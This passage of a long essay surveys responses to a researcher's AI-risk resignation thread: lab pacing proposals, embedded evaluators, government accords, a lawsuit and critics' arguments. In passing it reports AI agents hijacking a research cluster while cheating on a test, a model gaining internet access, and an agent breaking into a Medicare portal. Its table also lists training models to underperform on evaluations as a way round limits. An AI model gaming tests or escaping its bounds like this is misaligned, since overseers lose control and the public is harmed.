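The breadth of the list makes it weak evidence for Coxon's main claim. Verdon presumably signed for some reason other than a belief that AI is moving too fast. People who fear extinction could sign alongside people who dislike monopolies or think the safety talk is a sales pitch. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said that the signatories agree about very little except how dangerous it is when a company mistakes "its own dominance" for "the greater good". That objection to one company's power is closer to Coxon's argument about consent than to his argument about risk.

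The statement also isn't a claim that Anthropic is less careful than OpenAI. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, went further, saying in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed". They could be right even if Anthropic is the most careful lab. Suppose Anthropic has a 60% chance of building superintelligence first and would then have a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while a rival has a 20% chance of being first and would then have a 30% chance of causing one. Anthropic would account for nine percentage points of risk and the rival for six. Adler's remark doesn't settle whether the world would be safer without Anthropic, because somebody else would be first instead.

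Anthropic doesn't seem to have answered the statement directly. Ten days later, a spokesperson told Nolan that the company had sought "a race to the top on safety", to show that a company could build AI carefully and succeed commercially, and that it remained true to its vision. The spokesperson repeated Anthropic's rationale but didn't address the statement's most specific charge, that the company had weakened its pledges. If competition leads a company that is trying to set the standard to weaken its commitments, other companies have less reason to strengthen their own.

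### Resigning or staying

In the thread, Coxon asked other employees to "call for different conditions", which they could also do without leaving. He didn't ask anyone to resign, although Nolan wrote in September that Coxon had called on other employees to follow his lead.

Safety researchers have a good case for staying. Marks wrote that he works at Anthropic because he hopes his research will reduce the chance of extinction. If he left, the company would still build its next model, with one fewer person who knows how to look for deception in it. Alberto describes what might happen if everyone like him left. The enthusiasts would be free to rush with those people no longer there to slow things down, so that "two years will become one year". Insiders can also say things that outsiders can't, and Hubinger's post was so striking because he still had his job.

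The case for leaving is stronger for someone like Coxon, whose daily work sped up development of the systems he feared. The usual reply is that the company would hire somebody else, which is roughly what Liu told himself at DeepSeek. If everyone with scarce skills reasons this way, the race continues with the help of people who all wish it would stop. One resignation barely slows a lab with thousands of employees, but the lab would have trouble replacing a third of its best pretraining researchers if they left in the same month.

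Leaving also makes it easier to speak. Bot Mutiny mentions reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Whatever the merits of those cases, they could easily make other employees more careful about what they say. A former employee is still bound by confidentiality but can't be fired. Coxon's warning also reached far more people than an internal Slack message could have.

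Another reason for safety researchers to consider leaving is that their presence may help their employer more than the world. Alberto thinks AI companies keep worried people around because "it's good business to be seen caring about not killing everyone". If a lab used its safety team mainly to reassure customers and recruits, an excellent researcher could make the race worse by making it look respectable. Staff who stay can guard against this by deciding in advance what would make them leave, such as the company releasing a model despite a failed safety test or breaking another commitment. Otherwise they can always find a reason to put off leaving until the next model.

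## What Coxon asked for and what followed

Coxon put his remedies in the last two posts of the thread. He was hopeful about pacing agreements between American labs, but thought preventing a global race might take "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". He also asked lab researchers whether they should "call for different conditions", and made no request of anyone else, including Congress and the president.

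### Fortune's complaint

Some readers thought Coxon had asked for far too little. Forlini (2026) complained in the Fortune article *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* that Coxon had failed to answer the essential question of what people are supposed to do. Coxon suggested no legislation, named no project to shut down and no leader who should resign, and shared no emails or screenshots showing that a company had ignored a danger.

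Coxon did offer answers. He suggested a pacing agreement and a temporary ban, and he told the Journal that no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. But Forlini is right that these answers are vague, and a senator couldn't have turned the thread into a law without inventing nearly all the details. In interviews Coxon added little except that the builders would welcome an international body to set a reasonable pace.

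The demand for leaked documents is less fair. Documents would help prove that a company had secretly broken its own rules, but Coxon said he hadn't seen Anthropic cut corners, and his main objection was to something the labs discussed openly. Documents would have been more useful for supporting his claim that executives are more frightened in private, which readers have to take on trust.

### The July letter

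The labs had been talking about a slowdown for months. On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Coxon signed the letter, which had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026), and 1,324 a few days later, according to the software developer Simon Willison.

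The signatories' only request was that the American government back international work on the technical and political means to "deliberately pace the frontier" when AI does much of the work of developing AI. They reasoned that AI research might soon accelerate beyond anyone's ability to control the results, that each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet had a way to slow everyone down together.

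Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague, and suggested that the signatories had the regulatory climate in mind. That summer Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials had made OpenAI delay the full release of another. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that the signatories wanted to prepare for a slowdown and weren't calling for one now. Amodei could therefore sign while Anthropic was still speeding up.

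Some signatories went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who was lead author on the sparse circuits paper Coxon had worked on, wrote that AI's ability to create better AI could reach a critical point, like a runaway nuclear chain reaction. He added that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

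Axios reported that, the day after the launch, Altman told reporters he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials and that OpenAI had helped to shape the letter's language. So six weeks before Coxon resigned, the heads of both companies he accused had backed the idea of being able to slow down. Coxon went beyond the letter by suggesting that people might actually have to stop for a while. Because the letter came first, it is hard to credit his thread with later steps towards pacing, many of which could have happened without it.

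### How labs could slow down together

A pacing agreement has to limit something that an outsider can measure, and every obvious choice has a loophole.

| What the agreement limits | How someone could check | How a lab could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used to train a model | Chip counts, electricity use and training records | Use better training methods |
| Time between new models | Start and finish dates of training runs | Make each new model a bigger jump |
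| Scores on capability tests | Evaluators run the tests themselves | Train the model to do badly on them |
| Use of AI to do AI research | Evaluators inspect logs inside the company | Call the research ordinary programming |

Computing power is the easiest of the four to measure, but limiting it might not achieve much. In Cotra's illustration of how Anthropic's pace could have doubled, computing power contributed 0.5 to the new total of 2 and better methods contributed 1.5. If an agreement stopped training runs from growing but methods kept improving as quickly, progress would fall only from 2 to 1.5, still 50% faster than before AI began helping so much. To address Coxon's main worry, an agreement would probably have to limit the use of AI in AI research, which is the hardest of the four to check.

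Four days after the thread, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that each frontier lab give a team from an outside organisation such as METR permanent access similar to an employee's. The team would report incidents, check whether the company kept its safety commitments, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. A lab willing to slow down if it trusted its rivals to do the same could then rely on the evaluators' reports. The evaluators could report whether a rival had kept to the agreement without revealing its secrets.

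Competition law is another obstacle, since companies that agree to hold back a product can violate that law even if their motives are good. Amodei says some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Coxon wrote as if labs could make agreements with each other on their own, but they may need at least the government's permission.

Labs that don't sign could catch up, whether they are American or Chinese. If the signatories have a lead of *L* months and slow to a fraction *s* of their old speed, a rival that keeps going at the old speed draws level after

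*L* ÷ (1 − *s*) months.

With a six-month lead, the signatories could slow to half speed for 12 months before a rival caught up, or to three-quarters speed for 24 months. They could have longer if rivals depend partly on copying them, because a slower leader leaves less to copy. Restricting China's access to advanced chips could also gain them time. Amodei wants the United States to keep its export controls while it seeks China's cooperation on safety.

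### What a temporary ban would need

Taken literally, a ban on "improving model capabilities" would cover much more than training larger models. It would also forbid a programmer from giving an existing model a better search tool. A law would need to name a narrower activity, such as training frontier models, which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety called for pausing in November. According to *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026), the neurotechnology entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that a ban would require "an exhaustive surveillance state".

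Hodak's objection is much stronger against a long ban than a short one. The largest training runs need huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity, so inspectors could find them without monitoring personal computers. But as methods improve, the same capability takes fewer chips. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today and that the requirement halves every year. After three years it would take 12,500, and after ten years about 100. Inspectors could enforce a one-year ban by concentrating on a few dozen buildings, but a ten-year ban would have to cover ordinary offices or stop the research that reduces the number of chips needed.

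Someone also has to decide when the ban ends. If it ends on a fixed date, companies can spend the time collecting chips and ideas, then advance suddenly when it ends. If it lasts until somebody shows how to control a superintelligence, it may never end, and companies would press whoever judges the evidence to accept weak evidence.

Coxon suggested the ban to prevent a global race, so it would have to include China. A ban in the United States alone could encourage Chinese companies to try to take the lead. It would make more sense for the United States to offer a ban that takes effect once China accepts the same terms and each side can inspect the other's data centres.

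The "different conditions" Coxon wanted researchers to demand would not require a treaty. Staff at a lab could, for example, refuse to start a training run until outside evaluators had approved the plan for monitoring it, and they would know at once if managers went ahead anyway. But the researchers would first have to agree on a condition, and Coxon didn't propose one. More than 1,000 of them agreed on a request to the government in the July letter, but that is much less risky than giving an employer an ultimatum.

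### What the companies did

Amodei's essay was the most significant response from a company, but the thread probably didn't prompt it. He gives two reasons for changing his mind about the need to slow down, and neither is Coxon's resignation. The first is that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer because it helps build its successors. The second is the Hugging Face attack. He worries that in 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

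He saw little point in a pause in 2023 because he thought the models of that period were too weak to deceive anyone significantly or act coherently in the world. In his view, studying them to learn about dangerous AI was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. But he thinks even an extra year or two with today's models could greatly reduce the risk.

The thread may have affected when Amodei published. In *Should we put the brakes on AI?*, a collection of expert comments from New Zealand's Science Media Centre, Tribe (2026) places the chief executives' calls for a slowdown "in the wake of" the hacking incidents and Coxon's resignation, but that phrase gives only the order of events. Amodei came closest to acknowledging Coxon on 13 September, when he told CNN that he mostly agreed with Coxon.

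Coxon called the essay "great" and "a substantial step towards what I was talking about" in ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026). He seems to have been willing to accept much less than a ban, at least as a start. paddo was less impressed, noting that Amodei's version of pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators whatever its rivals did, but he did not commit to slowing down by any particular amount.

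*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk both welcomed the plan. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but doubts that the industry should police itself. He notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing down. A slowdown that preserves everyone's position benefits the leading company most, which is a reason to let someone else set the terms, though it doesn't make slowing down a bad idea.

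OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* that a research model had gained limited access to the internet, so the pause was a response to that incident, not to Coxon. OpenAI had also paused before Coxon's thread. Altman said in July that the Hugging Face attack had forced the company to stop training, and Axios reported that on 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning. OpenAI had therefore already shown that a lab can stop briefly on its own, though a lab gives up far less by stopping for eleven days than for a year.

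After the September pause, OpenAI cut live internet access from its frontier training. It also has a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. These changes make a future slowdown easier to carry out, but they don't oblige OpenAI to slow down.

On 30 November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and outlined a possible federal law. It would require companies to assess risks, accept testing and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and provide for pacing the frontier more generally. The speed limits are the closest any lab's chief executive came to Coxon's central demand, because they would forbid the final stage of what he accused the labs of racing towards. But Amodei rejected a ban, writing that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and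 undesirable".

He also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted this, and he doesn't seem to have credited the thread. Smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and it will try waiting 14 days before using each new model for capabilities research.

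Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The effect is small because other companies carry on as before, and Anthropic's researchers can use the six weeks to test ideas that make the January model better.

The 14-day wait probably slows Anthropic's research only slightly too. If Anthropic finished a model every ten weeks and each one made research 20% faster than the last, using the old model for the first two weeks would reduce the research it gets done by about 3%.

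If every frontier lab stopped large training runs for the same six weeks, dangerous capabilities would probably be delayed by much more than three days. The estimate therefore supports Coxon's view that coordination matters more than one company's restraint. Anthropic's delay may still have been useful, because the company said it wanted the time for security and alignment, and better security could prevent a disaster even if dangerous capabilities arrived no later.

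In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports much of the proposed law and agrees with Amodei that states should remain free to set stricter rules in most areas and that companies should stay liable for harm. But he thinks Amodei relies too much on the idea that good management and moderate caution can make the risks very small. He considers even Anthropic's best standards "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence.

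### Congress and Westminster

Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal was the closest to Coxon's ban, and it came before the thread. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* reports that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had said the week before the thread that they would soon introduce a joint bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress had set up a federal system to regulate it. Coxon could have answered much of Forlini's complaint by mentioning this bill, which at least says when the pause would end. Sanders also invited senators to a briefing the following week on AI's "extraordinary dangers", according to Axios. The thread gave both the bill and the briefing a bigger audience.

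Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, responded directly to Coxon, calling the thread "scary as hell". His reaction matters because he chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, which handles much of the legislation on technology. But the comment doesn't commit him to supporting a pause. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, also named Coxon in his response, saying that how to protect people from such risks was one of the "defining political questions of our time".

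Two British politicians made more specific proposals within about 48 hours. According to Lichtenberg, a former Treasury minister called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed banning the development of "out-of-control" models. He counts both as part of the response to Coxon but quotes neither of them crediting the thread. A treaty would at least address the global race, which Coxon thought was the harder problem. A British ban would have little direct effect on Coxon's former employers, both based in San Francisco.

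Other American politicians were responding at least partly to the chief executives. The House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, urged lawmakers to "act urgently" on the weekend of Amodei's essay. A few days later, Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, said the industry "can't" protect Americans and asked for binding rules, according to International Business Times UK's *Chris Murphy Says AI Industry 'Can't' Protect Americans* (2026). At the end of November, Amodei was still outlining what a federal law might contain.

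### The White House

President Trump initially dismissed fears of AI destroying humanity, calling them a "hoax" on 14 September, the Associated Press reported. Coxon had voiced that fear six days earlier, and Amodei's essay had come out two days earlier, so Trump may have had either man in mind, or neither.

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six technology companies announced a voluntary safety accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's main elements as internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) adds that the audits would be independent and that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. At the announcement, he also backed the rapid expansion of data centres. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence,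 Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

The accord provides some of the checking that a pacing agreement would need, but it doesn't limit the pace of development. An auditor can confirm that a company follows its own rules, but this will slow the company down only if the rules require it to slow down. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." These terms are almost the opposite of what Coxon wanted, even though they require more outside scrutiny than the companies had accepted before.

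There was even less progress on the global race. In early October, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump had turned down cooperation despite progress at a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping. The two countries did agree on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a small step that Amodei praised. A hotline could help contain an accident but doesn't limit what either country builds.

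Trump's tone then softened. On 4 October he announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", according to the Washington Examiner. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. He doesn't seem to have credited Coxon for any of these moves. The hacking incidents, the chief executives' appeals and the approaching midterm elections gave him other reasons to look concerned about AI.

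### The lawsuit

On 12 November, the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, Claims Journal reported. If they won, five of the leading developers would have to stop at the same time, which no voluntary agreement had achieved.

The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Their argument resembles Coxon's question of why people who believe this are still building AI. But he was never a company leader, and there is no sign that his thread prompted the suit.

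The nonprofits face a difficult case. Under California's unfair competition law, a private plaintiff normally has to show that it has already lost money or property because of the practice it is challenging, but the main harm here is a possible future catastrophe. An American court also couldn't stop a Chinese developer, so Coxon's worry about a global race would remain even if the nonprofits won completely.

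### Public opinion

Polls from before the thread show that Americans were already hostile to the AI industry's data centres. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey cited by Lichtenberg, 64% said that building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried that electricity would become more expensive. Gallup and The Economist/YouGov each found that at least 71% opposed a data centre in their own area. But people can oppose a data centre because of its noise or its effect on their bills, so these polls are weak evidence of concern about extinction.

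Common Dreams also reports in a headline that 63% of Americans fear AI could end humanity. This does not show that Coxon's warning increased the fear, because the headline gives no date or pollster and the fear was common long before. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in May 2023, 61% of Americans said that AI could threaten civilisation. If each poll had about 1,000 respondents, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to four percentage points, and the two questions were probably different.

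Nobody seems to have published polls that could measure the thread's effect. A pollster would have had to ask the same question just before 8 September and again by the 11th, because Amodei's essay appeared on the 12th and could also have changed people's minds.

### Coxon since September

Coxon kept giving interviews. On 13 September he told ABC News that he "wasn't actually hoping for any big response". This is a little surprising, since he had given a national newspaper an exclusive, but he may have expected a much smaller response. He also said that conversations about the big risks of AI had become more frequent in recent months and came up about twice a week, regardless of where in the company people worked.

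Four days later he appeared on PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026), after OpenAI announced six new cases of "concerning or unexpected" behaviour by its models. Coxon was still warning about rapid, unregulated AI development in early October, as the comedian Jon Stewart mocked Trump's voluntary accord on *The Daily Show*, according to International Business Times UK's *Jon Stewart Mocks Trump Strategy on AI Self-Regulation* (2026).

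Coxon campaigned on television and in person, speaking at the protest outside Anthropic's headquarters on 19 November. He doesn't seem to have announced a new job, either in independent commentary or at the kind of auditing body he told WIRED he might join.

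## How sceptical and satirical columnists answered

Columnists and newsletter writers began answering Coxon the day after he posted. Many accepted that people at the labs were frightened but disagreed with him about what the public should conclude.

### A story the industry tells

In *I don't believe AI will kill us all*, Kat Tenbarge (2026) calls apocalyptic predictions a "tried-and-true way to build market hype" and influence regulation. After she shared a sceptical post about Coxon, anxious followers sent her a large number of messages. She complains that AI companies profit from such fear while everyone else suffers from AI's pollution, disinformation and fake nude images.

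Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, gives a fuller version of the argument, published in Prospect on 7 October. It runs roughly like this:

1. The AI industry has spent years promoting a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand.
2. Journalists and politicians have few means of questioning technologists, so they have accepted the industry's terms.
3. They therefore assume that the people who build AI know best whether it will kill everyone, and hardly ask where that belief came from.
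4. Critics should challenge this framing instead of arguing about probabilities.

Ball doesn't accuse the builders of lying, because he thinks they now seem to believe the myth themselves. He describes how the *Newsnight* presenter Victoria Derbyshire could only reply "Wow. Oh my god." when Hinton endorsed Hubinger's estimate. She could usefully have asked Hinton how anyone arrives at such a figure, since he has himself called these estimates wild guesses.

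Ball is right that knowing how to train a model doesn't make someone an expert on what a superintelligence would do. But the extinction story is older than the companies he blames for it. He mentions Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and Stephen Hawking's warnings, and neither man ran an AI company. Brian Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, notes that fear of extinction was ostensibly why Musk funded OpenAI. So the fear helped create the industry, which then spread the fear much more widely. A critic who rejects the framing still has to say which step of Coxon's argument fails.

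### Whether a useful story must be false

On 15 October, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, responded to the easy mistake of concluding that the warning is false because AI companies benefit from it. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) lists three motives that critics attribute to the companies: making their products sound powerful, distracting people from present harms, and getting rules that shut out smaller competitors.

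He replies that experts outside the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues, over half of the 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. He also names Coxon among the people who gave up equity to warn the public. Some of the companies' leaders were worried long before they had anything to sell. In October 2013, when Amodei didn't work in technology, he discussed the danger of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to campaign about it.

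This is strong evidence that Amodei didn't invent the fear to raise Anthropic's share price. But an executive can sincerely believe in a danger and still prefer safety rules that also hurt smaller rivals.

The inference would fail even without Alexander's evidence. A financial motive makes the companies' warning weaker evidence of danger, but the warning is evidence of safety only if they would be more likely to give it when it was false than when it was true.

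Some people also benefit from the opposite claim. Tyler Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that industry insiders and political groups are largely responsible for spreading the idea that AI safety is a "psyop", and that they have their own reasons for wanting AI left unregulated. Tom Ough (2026), in *Welcome to the AI doom wars*, reports that Musk, who owns a frontier lab, used the term "psy op" about the alarm over Coxon. People in the industry can gain from saying that AI could kill everyone or from saying that it couldn't, so their gain doesn't show that either claim is false.

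### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

Ed Zitron (2026), in *AI Is Already In Dangerous Hands*, complains that Coxon never mentioned the suicides and killings linked to ChatGPT, or the gas turbines that pollute Black communities near data centres. Rebecca Solnit (2026), in *Yes They Want to Kill Us*, passes on a similar point from climate campaigners, who say nobody needs to wonder whether AI might destroy the world when its data centres already burn so much fossil fuel. One planned Amazon-backed data centre in Texas could have a 7.65-gigawatt gas plant. Solnit also cites a CNN report that the American military "almost started a war" with China because of a false AI-assisted report that a Chinese ship was carrying nuclear components.

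Zack Korman (2026) argues in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* that the labs' fixation on a coming "machine god" makes ordinary dangers worse. His example is an OpenAI agent that broke into a Medicare portal.

These critics are right that AI's present harms deserve attention. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction draws attention away from those harms. In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its immediate effects on society, or about its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

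This is strong evidence against the idea that readers have a fixed amount of worry to share out. It is weaker evidence about newsrooms and parliaments, which have limited time. A committee that spends an afternoon on superintelligence has less time for chatbots and suicide. Reading a few headlines in an experiment is also very different from following weeks of coverage.

Merchant tells people that AI won't exterminate them, but suggests that this fear may strengthen the movement against what technology companies are already doing, such as mass surveillance and replacing workers. Tenbarge, Solnit and Zitron did something similar by using the interest in Coxon to get people to read about present harms. Some policies would also serve both causes. A limit on new data centres, for example, would reduce pollution and slow the training of larger models.

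Zitron's other complaint, about responsibility, is that Coxon treats language models as an unstoppable force when they are "poorly-programmed cloud software" run by some of the world's largest companies. This is a fair criticism of much of the talk about rogue agents, and OpenAI's failure to monitor its tests was a human one. But it is an odd charge against Coxon, whose thread begins by accusing two named companies of acting irresponsibly.

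Zitron also mocks Coxon for telling CBS that AI could make ten thousand copies of itself, objecting that a large model takes up terabytes. File size is a minor obstacle, because a data centre link running at 100 gigabits per second can copy a terabyte in 80 seconds. Finding enough chips would be much harder. A one-terabyte model needs about 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, so running ten thousand separate copies would take about 130,000 chips. An AI inside a frontier lab might have access to that many, but an escaped one would find it very difficult to get them.

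### The belief as a creed

Other critics compared the fear of superintelligence to a religion. Newport guessed that the labs were influenced by what the writer Adam Becker calls a "technological salvation ideology", which holds that a digital god will either heal the world or destroy it.

Ian Duncan makes a longer case in the essay "Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse", which appeared in Chinese as Huxiu's *性、AI与末日浩劫* (2026). He traces the warning to the rationalists, a 25-year-old internet subculture that formed around Yudkowsky. In December 2025 nearly 500 people gathered in a Berkeley concert hall for a ceremony about humanity's possible extinction. A choir of 28 sang, and the chandeliers went out one by one. Many in the audience worked for organisations trying to build AI or contain it.

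People who share rituals, a prophet and a predicted end of the world may believe the prediction for reasons other than evidence. If so, their agreement gives outsiders little evidence about AI, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. Georges Lemaître, who first proposed that the universe began as a "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest, and some physicists distrusted the idea because it sounded like Genesis. Astronomers settled the matter by finding radiation left over from the early universe.

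A creed also shouldn't change much in response to evidence, but *AI 2027* moved its forecasts later after publication and then much earlier in November 2026. Religious groups have moved their dates too, though usually because one had passed. But these forecasts are about when AI will surpass people, and it is harder to say what would convince the forecasters that a superintelligence wouldn't be dangerous.

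Duncan grants that Coxon may be sincere. His main worry is that the people who evaluate AI companies and the people they evaluate belong to the same circle of 40 or 50 acquaintances. He wants compulsory disclosure of interests, independent replication of results and outside supervision. These measures would be sensible whether or not superintelligence is dangerous, and they would improve Amodei's plan to place evaluators inside the labs.

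A critic can call the believers a cult and still think the danger is real. In *Inside the cult of Anthropic*, Matthew d'Ancona (2026) mocks the company's pious claims about averting an AI apocalypse, but he thinks its stock market listing and the speed of the technology are bringing one closer.

### Wrong whether or not the belief is true

Newport doesn't believe that the labs can build superintelligence, but he was as angry as anyone who does. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he argues that the conduct of Anthropic's staff is morally intolerable even if they are mistaken about AI. They say that their technology could kill everyone and that they don't yet have a plan to prevent it, yet they carry on. In his view, nobody may knowingly take such a risk with other people's lives.

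Suppose a coach driver thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the brakes will fail, but drives 50 passengers down a mountain anyway. If a mechanic later finds that the brakes were perfect, the company should still sack him, because he was reckless given what he believed.

Anthropic's staff could reply that the coach driver can keep everyone safe by staying parked, whereas somebody else will build superintelligence if Anthropic doesn't. Newport hardly considers this reply. He writes that the staff have "no interest in stopping", although Marks had said that many people at AI companies desperately want to slow down. Newport's argument is also weaker against Hubinger and Marks, whose job is to make AI safer, than against the company that decides to train the next model.

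If superintelligence is impossible or harmless, a ban on advanced AI would give up its benefits without preventing an extinction. Newport avoids this problem with a narrower proposal, that the companies stop working on the kind of unsupervised agent behind the summer's attacks. Such agents could do a lot of damage without being superintelligent, and he compares giving them hacking tools to strapping a weedwhacker to a dog. He blames the "eccentric way" a few companies pursue AI, not AI progress itself.

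Newport thinks his proposal would cost Anthropic and OpenAI almost nothing in projected revenue. That seems too optimistic, because customers want agents that can work for long periods without help. The labs also sometimes remove safeguards to test what a model could do if misused. If they stopped, they might learn of some abilities only when criminals used them. Requiring such tests to run under constant monitoring, on machines without internet access, would achieve most of what Newport wants with fewer drawbacks.

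### Pinker and Alexander

Steven Pinker, the Harvard psychologist, has doubted predictions of AI doom since at least 2018. On 20 September, Alexander challenged him to a public debate because he was annoyed by Pinker's social media posts. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), saying that such debates reward clever put-downs, but repeated that most extinction scenarios are "preposterous". Their exchange is about AI risk in general rather than Coxon's thread, though Alexander names Coxon in his essay on corporate plots.

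Pinker argues that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. He rejects the idea that intelligence is a quantity of power that can increase without limit.

Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that later models will be more intelligent again and at some point surpass people. He thinks progress will level off eventually, but sees no good reason to expect that to happen just below human level. He also reminds Pinker of their debate in 2022, when GPT-3 couldn't work out how many trophies were on a table after someone put down two and then another. Pinker doubted that larger models would overcome such failures, but GPT-4 did.

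Alexander's argument is stronger here. AI has since proved famous conjectures that had defeated mathematicians for generations, so in at least one field its limit isn't just below human ability. But Pinker's point about experiments still holds. A superintelligence couldn't work out how a new virus behaves in the human body just by thinking. It could run experiments or persuade people to run them, but needing them would make a plan to kill everyone slower and easier to discover.

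Pinker also doubts that AI would want power. In 2022 he mocked the idea that an intelligent tool would develop an "alpha-male lust for domination". Readers commenting on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* objected that he had overlooked instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI could seek power because it is useful for other goals, without enjoying it. The July attack supports part of this objection, since OpenAI's agents took over a research cluster while trying to cheat on a test.

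Pinker's remaining argument is that people have often predicted the end of the world and have always been wrong. This record is less informative than it looks, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction, but it is still a good reason to start with a low estimate. Suppose people have made 1,000 such predictions and all have failed, so a reader gives the next one a 0.1% chance. If the evidence about AI is 50 times more likely if the danger is real than if it isn't, the reader's estimate should rise to about 5%. A reader who finds the evidence uninformative should stay at 0.1%.

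In his second essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) makes fun of *AI 2027* by pointing out that 2027 was about six weeks away. However, *AI 2027* had given that year as the most likely date for the arrival of very advanced AI. In the passage Pinker quotes, the AI kills everyone in mid-2030.

Alexander and Pinker disagree less about policy. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a parody in Rand's voice, Hollis Robbins (2026) observes that both consider AI dangerous and think governments should regulate it but not ban it. Five days before his second essay, Pinker signed the statement calling Anthropic unsafe.

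### Columnists who took it seriously

The comedian Andrew Doyle took the warning seriously. In *Will AI kill us all?*, Doyle (2026) rejects the comparison with the Luddites, who smashed machines that threatened their wages, and points out that Coxon had helped to train the models he fears. He also rejects a comparison with Guy McPherson, an ecology professor who predicted that no humans would be left by 2026, because many of the people warning about AI have formidable credentials.

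McPherson was a professor, though, so credentials can't be the only difference. A more important difference is that hardly any climate scientists agreed with him, while a large share of AI researchers consider extinction a real possibility. Doyle calls superintelligence "the creation of gods", which a critic like Duncan would probably count as more evidence of a creed.

Ough asked whether whistleblowers should be trusted. He described in detail the suspicions about Coxon's supporters and their donors. He also gave the donors' explanation, which was that they had invested in Anthropic to help steer a more responsible company. He was struck by how quickly sceptics had attacked a warning that chief executives had been giving for years.

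### The jokes

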